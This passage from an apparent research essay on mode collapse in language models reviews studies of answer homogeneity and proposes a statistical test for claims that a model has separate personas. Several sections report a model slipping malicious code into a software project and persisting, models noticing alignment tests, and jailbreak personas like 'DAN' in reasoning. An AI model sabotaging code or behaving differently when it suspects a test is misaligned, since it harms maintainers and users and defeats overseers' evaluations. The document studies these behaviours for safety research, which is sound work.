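Twenty of the categories also appear in a study of American students from around 2004. The most common answer took 36% of the students' first responses on average, compared with 69% of the models' answers. This isn't a matched experiment, because the students listed as many examples as they could and came from a narrow population. But pooling eight answers from each model doesn't explain the gap. In the 14 categories with full human data, when Parikh gave each model one vote, the top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The models also aren't just repeating common words. If they had drawn from the same answers in proportion to each word's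 frequency in ordinary text, the top answer would have averaged 12% instead of 63%.

For some tasks, a model's output can be compared with a correct distribution. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), numbers in the text implied the correct probability of each option. Chat models gave their top option too much probability, by an average of 29% to 50% depending on the model.

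In longer texts, models repeat some words and phrases very often but also use many rare ones. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, had 16 open-weight models write more than 1.1 million poems, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Models in the Ministral family opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". But even the model that rhymed the fewest different words rhymed nearly 3,800. Each model's most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of its rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. That comparison probably overstates the difference, because the human collection has only 1,442 poems. A larger collection contains many more pairs that occur once or twice, so its top 1% includes more pairs.

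Matthews and Hamilton also found that models collapse in different ways. Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. A study that pooled several models could therefore find clusters that reflect only the words each model overuses.

When a prompt rules out a model's most common answers, other answers often become common instead. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. With an ordinary prompt, two characters drawn at random from the same batch had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. When the prompt banned the most overused names, other names took their place. The researchers reduced the figure to 0.4% by keeping a running count of names and steering each new story away from those already used. Parikh saw the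 same kind of displacement after asking 44 models for an unusual fruit. Durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%.

### Where the variety is lost

Both formulas above describe training on rewards or human preferences, yet much of the narrowing seems to happen earlier. The first stage of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Parikh tested open models whose developers had published a version after each stage, sampling every prompt 20 times. These are the results for OLMo 3.1 32B:

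| Stage | Answers matching the 105 models' favorite | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally common answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 23% | 3.19 | 9.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54% | 1.35 | 2.5 |
| Preference training | 58% | 1.15 | 2.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 1.09 | 2.1 |

Part of the first drop comes from the model learning to answer at all, since a base model may continue a question with something that isn't an answer. Parikh therefore also read the probabilities of about six leading answers per category directly from the networks. The base models already ranked the 105 models' favorite answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

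Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether supervised fine-tuning creates such favorites or only brings out existing ones. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. The model nonetheless developed a clear favorite comparison for four of the five topics. They then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data and sampled 100 new metaphors per topic. The added comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of samples when it was already the most common one, and in 1% to 12% when it was the sixth most common. The model didn't learn comparisons to food, such as "time is a sandwich", from a single example, but it did learn the one for time when the data repeated it five to seven times.

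Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies convergence but doesn't introduce it. The repetition experiment limits that conclusion, and so does a test in which Parikh asked the model from each training stage of OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word 200 times. The base model never chose "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer at 14%, although the word occurred in only 395 of the 2.15 million training examples. Its share then fell to 7% after preference training and 2% after reinforcement learning. Mingyi Liu, in a 2026 paper that Parikh discusses, used a different measure and found that the main loss of variety occurred during preference training. Which stage reduces variety most may depend on the developer's recipe and on what researchers count as variety. For OLMo's one-word answers, at least, typicality bias in preference training can explain only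 a small part of the loss.

### Two clusters or forty-four

Counts of clusters can be unreliable, as the most prominent claim about homogeneity shows. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted clusters in several ways.

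| Method | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Spectral clustering, based on links between similar answers | 4 |
| Density-based clustering | 5 |
| Mixture model with the lowest BIC, 128 dimensions | 42 |
| Mixture model with the lowest BIC, 256 dimensions | 44 |

All of these numbers come from the same texts. The high BIC counts are unsurprising, because component shapes that are even slightly wrong readily produce extra groups. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, a thief in 4.5% and something related to weaving in 3.3%. The answers are very concentrated, but "two clusters" is the wrong description because there is one dominant idea and many rare ones.

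Their other main objection is to the standard of comparison. Jiang and colleagues measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They treated values above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, partly because answers to unrelated prompts typically score only about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas also exceed 0.8, depending on how they decided which ideas were different. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is still above the 20% to 32% baseline, but the gap is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggested.

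They also disputed the conclusion that only changes to training can help. Across 12 topics and 15 models, simple changes to the prompt, such as asking for an original metaphor without clichés, made the embeddings more varied. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and more answers could not be classified.

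Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that models are diverse, but they note that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to compare with. People also compare time to a river. Schaeffer's team ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but didn't use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Parikh partly fills this gap by comparing models with students, and avoids having to choose a similarity threshold by matching exact words. The results support the view that models are less varied than people, but only for one-word answers.

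### Simulated populations that polarize

Researchers also use language models to simulate groups of people, such as survey respondents, by assigning a different character to each conversation. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,144 character profiles with up to 26 attributes, including age, country, politics and hobbies. They had eight models answer 44 personality questions as each character and compared the results with answers from 2,058 Americans.

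To measure clustering, they used the Hopkins statistic:

H = Σu / (Σu + Σw)

Here u is the distance from a random point in the space of possible answers to the nearest character, and w is the distance from a sampled character to its nearest neighbor. If characters are scattered at random, the two distances are similar and H is about 0.5. If they form tight clumps with empty space between them, H approaches 1. H was 0.57 for the Americans and from 0.65 to 0.91 for seven of the eight models.

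A model can follow each profile well and still produce an unrealistic population. Each profile set the character's level on five traits to low, neutral or high. In five models, the rank correlation between the assigned level and the resulting score was above 0.9. But in those models, characters assigned a high level of a trait scored 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations above those assigned a low level, averaged over the traits. Differences between human groups, such as men and women, are usually 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations.

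That human comparison favors the models' critics too much, because men and women are not groups selected for having high or low traits. If we compare the top and bottom thirds of people on a normally distributed trait, their means differ by about 4.1 within-group standard deviations, even though the trait is continuous. The models produce even larger gaps, so they do exaggerate. Some of the clumping may also come from offering only three levels per trait. Either way, the groups follow the profiles, so they reflect the prompt and don't show that a model has hidden modes.

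The form of the collapse also depends on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, trained for role-play, gave the middle rating in 84% of its personality answers but used a wider range of ratings than any other model on moral questions. Adding more characters brought the simulated populations only slightly closer to the human one, and additional role-play training did not bring them closer in either of the two model families tested. In the Llama pair, this training cut the share of human respondents with a simulated character close to them from 47% to 16%. Most of the eight models were open-weight, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

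### Effects on the search for hidden modes

Mode collapse can make a model with one persona look as if it has several. Suppose a model has two stock answers to each of ten questions, gives them 80% and 20% of the time, and chooses independently for each question. The answers to each question will form two tight, well-separated clusters, but knowing which stock answer the model gave to one question won't help predict its answer to another. Clustering whole conversations could produce more groups, since there are 1,024 possible combinations of answers and the most common one occurs in only 11% of conversations. If the model had several personas, its answers to different questions would be correlated.

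Collapse can also hide a mode that exists. Suppose a persona accounts for 5% of the reference model's answers and its answers earn 0.1 less reward than the rest. After training with a β of 0.05, its share falls to 0.7%, and a sample of 100 conversations would miss it about half the time. Training on a model's own output can have a similar effect. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports simulations in which a biased filter selected the samples for the next round of training. When these samples replaced the old data each round, the smallest component of a mixture vanished with 100 or 300 samples per round and almost vanished with 500.

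Typicality bias makes the size of a group of answers depend on how repetitive their wording is. A reference model might refuse a request half the time, always in the same sentence, and comply the other half in 100 equally likely wordings. If training raises the probability of each whole answer to the third power, refusals rise to 99.99% of answers. A real model wouldn't follow the formula exactly, but the example shows why a cluster that is small after training may have been a common behavior before it.

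A count of clusters therefore depends on the sampling setup as well as the model. When Parikh repeated the census with a requested temperature of 0, WizardLM-2 went from the fifth least typical model to the most typical. The setting had no visible effect on 47 of the 105 models as their providers served them, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, so an analyst can't assume that the requested temperature was used. Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Answers from the same model can also differ between hosts. In 38 of 96 categories, a compressed copy of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on a local computer had a different most common answer from the version available online.

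Small changes to the prompt can merge or split groups. When asked to name a gemstone, Parikh's models mostly chose diamond (30%), sapphire (27%), ruby (21%) or emerald (14%). When asked for a precious stone, they answered "diamond" 88% of the time. The starting token also affects the output when there is no question. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models generate text from only the special token that marks the start of a document. The results often resembled stock assistant replies beginning with "Certainly!" or "Sure!". Starting from one random token instead produced a mix of prose, code and mathematics.

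The language of the prompt can change apparent weights just as much. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models to choose at random among equivalent options, with 50 samples for each of 200 items. They scored the results from 0 (always the same choice) to 1 (all options equally common). On the text items, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78 in English and 0.18 in Chinese. For a choice between two options, those scores correspond to splits of about 77/23 and 97/3. An analyst would probably report two groups with the English prompt, but might see the smaller group as a few stray answers with the Chinese one.

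## How to test a claim of separate personas

The number of clusters found depends heavily on the prompt, the judge and the assumed cluster shapes, so a claim of separate personas needs a test with known error rates. The test below combines methods from the earlier sections. It is not a published protocol, but researchers used several of its steps on language models in 2025 and 2026.

A test for separate personas needs to be checked on simulated data, where the right answer is known. The closest precedent is van Rooyen (2026), *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, which addresses a different question, whether a number read from a model's activations jumps between two states or rises smoothly as a text gives more clues about an unnamed object. Van Rooyen took a statistical test from brain research and ran it on simulated data. With its original models, the test reported two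 states in 989 of 12,000 datasets that varied smoothly. A revised version reported two states in none of them and still detected two states in 599 of 600 datasets that had them, though these were all easy cases.

### Decisions before sampling

The analyst first writes down what the claim predicts. For example, "this model has a harmful persona" should mean that conversations from one fixed prompt fall into groups, and that a conversation's group predicts its answers on unrelated subjects. Before collecting data, the analyst also fixes the model version, host, temperature, judge, questions and rule for reporting groups, because someone who chooses these after seeing the data can usually find a combination that gives two clusters. A small pilot helps remove questions that every conversation answers alike, but its conversations should not count toward the result.

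As a running example, suppose the analyst samples 1,000 openings from one prompt and prepares 20 questions, four on each of five subjects: medicine, money, law, moral judgments and the model's description of itself.

Some of the questions should be tasks, because what a model says may not match what it does. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and stated that the project's maintainer was simulated. The researchers later added to the summary the model had been working from, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model carry on, with simulated tools, or asked it about the maintainer. As the evidence grew, the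 model more often answered that an attack would harm a real person, but even with all 16 additions, it kept attacking in every sample.

### Collecting the answers

The analyst asks each question in a separate copy of each opening, so none of the 20,000 answers can influence another. The analyst also continues each opening once as an ordinary conversation, asking all 20 questions in random order, to measure how much of the agreement between answers comes from the model reading its earlier ones.

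A model's answers can influence one another strongly enough to converge on one voice. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 science questions and 4 emotional ones. After 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling, which redraws each answer in light of the others, the model answered science questions in an emotional style and called photosynthesis "a sacred invitation". The paper describes this setup as lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave less consistent results.

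The openings are the independent observations, so the analyst must keep all the answers from one opening together when splitting or resampling the data. The openings should also be a random sample.

### Fitting the rival explanations

For yes/no answers, the three basic explanations differ in what determines the log odds of a harmful answer to question j:

No hidden variable: log odds = aⱼ

Continuous trait: log odds = aⱼ + bⱼθ

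K groups: log odds = aⱼₖ

Here θ is the conversation's position on the trait, and k is its group. With 20 questions, the trait model has 40 parameters if θ follows a standard normal distribution, and the two-group model has 41, so neither should fit much better just because it is more flexible. For judge scores, the analyst models the average score instead of the log odds and allows the noise to be skewed.

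The smooth-variation model and the separate-groups model need comparable flexibility to fit awkward data. The first should allow a skewed trait, and the second should allow rates to vary within a group. Otherwise the test can report separate states that don't exist, as it did in van Rooyen's simulations. The original smooth-variation model assumed that all the objects needed the same number of clues before the reading rose. When they needed different numbers, the reading at a given number of clues had risen for some objects but not others, so a two-state model fitted better. At the setting where the objects differed most, the test wrongly reported two states in 651 of 1,000 datasets. The revised model let the objects differ and allowed skew.

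*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair, 2026) uses a fully continuous analysis. Ten open-weight models repeatedly rated words on 14 scales, producing about 74.9 million ratings. Kriegmair divided the variation into four parts: what the models agree on about a word, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's stable opinions about particular words, and a remainder. The stable opinions accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average. This analysis can show that models differ, but it has no term for the conversation, so the effect of any hidden modes within a model would end up in the remainder.

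A clustering score can't replace the comparison of models. Shigemura supports the persona clusters described earlier with an average silhouette of 0.58. The silhouette of a point is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to other points in its own cluster and b is its average distance to points in the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means the clusters are far apart. But if scores are spread evenly along one scale and the analyst cuts them in half, the average silhouette is 0.63, although there are no groups. Shigemura used three scales, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a value of 0.58 clearly doesn't establish separate clusters.

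### Predicting new answers

The analyst fits each model to 800 of the openings and scores it on the other 200. The score is the difference in log probability per answer:

Δ = [ln P(answers | groups) − ln P(answers | trait)] / number of answers

A positive average favors groups. Van Rooyen uses the same measure because extra parameters help on new data only if they bring the model closer to the truth. Even a small average can be decisive, since 0.01 per answer over 20 answers in each of 200 conversations makes the data e⁴⁰ times as probable under the model with groups.

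A second check uses new questions. The analyst estimates each held-out conversation's group, or its position on the trait, from its answers on three subjects, and then predicts its answers on the other two. Both explanations predict that a conversation with many harmful answers will produce more, so a correlation between subjects isn't enough. What distinguishes them is the shape of the relationship. Take the beta distribution with parameters 0.6 and 2.4 and the two-group mixture that matches its first three moments. After 20 interchangeable questions, they give these chances that the next answer is harmful:

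| Harmful answers so far | Continuous trait | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 9% |
| 3 | 16% | 9% |
| 6 | 29% | 32% |
| 9 | 42% | 55% |
| 15 | 68% | 55% |

With a continuous trait, each additional harmful answer raises the forecast by the same amount, but with two groups, the forecast is nearly flat except for a steep rise around six harmful answers, where it is unclear which group applies. Variation within the groups would make this rise more gradual.

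The choice of questions also adds random variation to the results. Van Rooyen cites simulations by another team in which tests that ignored the sampling of stimuli rejected a true null hypothesis up to 60% of the time. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) accounts for this variation in seven pairs of models. It estimates persona effects on some questions and evaluates them on others, repeatedly resampling both sets and refitting the effects each time.

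### Simulated data without groups

The analyst next estimates how often the procedure detects groups that don't exist. They simulate 1,000 datasets of the same size from the best-fitting continuous model, which is the rival explanation to separate groups, and run the whole procedure on each, including the rounding of scores and the choice of K. This differs from the bootstrap test described earlier, which simulates data from a mixture with fewer groups.

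If the procedure reports groups in none of R datasets, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/R)

This limit is 0.3% for 1,000 datasets, and 59 are enough to bring it just under 5%. It applies only to the distribution the analyst simulated, so it is worth adding others that the procedure might mistake for groups, such as a strongly skewed trait or one with a peak at each end. The analyst should also simulate data from the best model with groups, to check that the procedure finds them.

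A test can lead to the right decisions and still give inaccurate estimates of uncertainty. At six of the twelve smooth settings, fewer than 90% of the revised test's 95% intervals contained the average estimate. Van Rooyen concludes that the test can't yet support a confirmatory result. The spread of Δ across simulated datasets is a useful check on any interval calculated from a formula.

A continuous distribution with two narrow humps could still pass for two groups, but for most practical purposes it would also act like them.

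### A second judge and a second scale

The analyst then rescores the same answers with a different judge and scale, and checks whether conversations stay in the same groups. If each scoring puts 20% of conversations in the harmful group, two unrelated groupings would agree on 68% of conversations by chance (0.2² + 0.8²), so the agreement has to be well above that.

When the model gives the ratings itself, using a second scale requires asking it again in a different form. Otherwise, a habit of giving extreme ratings, like the one Costa and Vicente found, could be mistaken for a second persona. Open-ended questions about the same moral issues have no rating scale, so groups that also appear in those answers are more convincing.

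### Two controls with known answers

Simulated data come from formulas, so they lack quirks found in real answers. The analyst can also use a language model to create real conversations in which the hidden structure is known.

To build a known mixture, the analyst runs 200 conversations under one system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and 800 under another. Every copy of an opening must keep its system prompt while the model answers. The analyst then removes the prompts and labels from the data. The procedure must find two groups, with weights close to 20% and 80%, and sort the conversations correctly. The two characters should be about as similar as the supposed personas, since almost any method could separate a pirate from a lawyer. Using several wordings of each system prompt, as Lu and colleagues did for their roles, makes each group vary more realistically.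 The analyst can then make the characters more alike and the smaller group rarer until the procedure fails, to learn what the procedure would miss.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) used part of this design to study sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The researchers prompted a model with several sycophantic personas, tested whether its activations formed separate groups without using the persona labels, and then checked the generated text. They concluded that sycophancy is a system of different modes. But the prompts created the groups, so the experiment is better evidence that clustering can recover known groups than that a model has such modes without those prompts.

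To test the procedure on a known continuum, the analyst steers an open-weight model along a trait direction, such as the Assistant Axis. The analyst draws one steering strength for each conversation from a smooth distribution and uses it in every copy of that conversation. The procedure must report no groups in the resulting data.

This control can fail even when the procedure is sound, because varying the steering strength smoothly may not vary the behavior smoothly. When Lu and colleagues steered models far from the Assistant, the models often shifted to a mystical, theatrical style. Xu and colleagues cite earlier reports that some traits hit a ceiling or resist steering. The analyst should first sample many answers at each strength, then use only a range in which behavior doesn't change suddenly.

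Even in that range, the rates of harm can have two peaks. Suppose the log odds of harm rise in proportion to the strength, the strengths are normally distributed, and the average rate is 50%. The distribution of rates then has two peaks whenever the standard deviation of the log odds exceeds √2, or about 1.41. The trait is still continuous and the trait model above describes it exactly, so a procedure that only counted peaks would fail this control.

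A matched version of the two controls uses steering for both. In one set of conversations, the steering strength is either −1 or +1 with equal probability. In the other, it follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both sets have the same mean and spread, so the procedure can identify which one contains groups only from the shape of the distribution.

### How many conversations

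If a mode has weight w, the chance of seeing it at least once in N conversations is 1 − (1 − w)ᴺ. For a mode with a weight of 1%, this chance reaches 95% at 299 conversations. Describing the mode takes many more conversations, and the last column uses 30 examples as a modest target for this.

| Weight of the mode | Conversations for a 95% chance of one example | Conversations for a 95% chance of 30 examples |
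|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | about 190 |
| 5% | 59 | about 790 |
| 1% | 299 | about 3,950 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 39,500 |

A single example gives only a rough estimate of how common the mode is. If one conversation in 299 belongs to it, the 95% confidence interval for its weight runs from about 0.01% to 1.9%. Estimating a weight of 1% to within a quarter of a percentage point takes about 6,100 conversations.

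These numbers assume that the analyst can recognize the mode whenever it appears. Suppose a mode appears in 1% of conversations, and 92% of answers in that mode are harmful, compared with 2% otherwise. If the analyst asks one question per conversation, about two-thirds of the harmful answers will come from ordinary conversations. If the analyst asks five questions and assigns a conversation to the mode when at least three answers are harmful, they will catch more than 99% of the mode's conversations and misclassify fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary conversations.

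The analyst can save money by asking five questions from every opening and then asking new questions from the unusual ones, but should still fit the models to the random sample.

### What each result would support

The rows below are possible results of the study with 1,000 openings.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Answers have a correlation of 0.25 within one conversation and 0.01 across copies | The model follows its earlier answers, and the opening sets no persona |
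| Copies of an opening agree about medicine but nothing else | An unstable habit in one subject |
| Copies agree across subjects, and the trait model predicts new conversations best | A trait that varies by degree |
| Groups predict best, but 300 of 1,000 simulated smooth datasets also give groups | No conclusion, since the false-alarm rate is about 30% |
| Groups predict best and both controls pass, but two judges agree on only 70% of conversations | Groups in the scores, probably created by the judge |
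| Groups predict best, both controls pass, and two judges agree on 97% of conversations | Separate behavioral modes for this model, prompt and temperature |
| No groups, and the procedure finds a known mixture at 5% but misses one at 1% | Probably no mode of 5% or more that is as distinct as the control's; rarer or subtler ones remain possible |
| No groups, and the procedure misses a known mixture at 20% | No conclusion, since the test is too weak |

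Even the sixth row is evidence only of distinct modes. To support a claim of separate personas, someone still has to read the answers and check that each group expresses one recognizable character.

If the groups hold up, branching at successive points can show when a conversation enters one. Bigelow and colleagues did this for single answers, and accepted that an outcome had changed suddenly only if at least one change point was more than nine times as probable as no change point.

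### Known labels and hidden groups

Researchers often split transcripts by a visible feature, such as whether the model writes that it suspects a test, and compare the two sets. This can be informative, but it doesn't discover hidden groups, because the researchers defined the groups themselves. Dividing any continuous trait into high and low values produces two groups with different averages. If a normally distributed trait is split at its mean, those averages differ by 1.6 standard deviations.

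Järviniemi and colleagues recorded such a label in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of samples, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often in their reasoning, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were better aligned or better at noticing tests. Because these results compare different models, they aren't evidence that any one model has separate suspicious and unsuspicious modes.

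The label also depends on how researchers obtain it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of samples while it worked, but when asked afterward, it said the purpose was at least partly to test alignment in 45%. Suspicion also isn't assigned at random, since an artificial-looking scenario might cause both suspicion and caution. *Propensity Inference* (2026) avoided this second problem by varying twelve features of the environment and measuring how each one changed behavior, though these are still known conditions.

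A label can still help in a search for hidden modes. The analyst adds it to the models as a predictor and checks whether groups remain among conversations with the same label. If the groups disappear, the label accounts for them. Wang and colleagues used a judge to find reasoning that mentions another persona, such as "AntiGPT" or "DAN", and such mentions are a promising label to test.

### What access to activations adds

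An analyst with access to activations can estimate a conversation's position on a trait before the model gives any scored answers. Such estimates can also reveal states that the model never puts into words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, a judge found internal evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior. The 43% is also the share of transcripts above a cut-off (6 on a scale from 1 to 10), so it doesn't show whether awareness comes in two states or in degrees.

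In the running example, the analyst would record one position for each of the 1,000 openings and look at the whole distribution. A gap would be worth investigating, but activations have thousands of dimensions, so some directions will show a gap by chance. If someone tests 5,000 directions at the 5% level in data without groups, about 250 will appear to show groups. The analyst should choose the direction using half the openings and test it on the other half. A gap might also reflect the topic or wording of the opening, so the position has to predict answers to new questions.

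The analyst can also edit an opening's activations in small steps, from one supposed group toward the other, and ask the same 20 questions at each step. If there are separate modes, answers on all five subjects should change together. If the answers on each subject change at a different step, a single switch between modes is an unlikely explanation.
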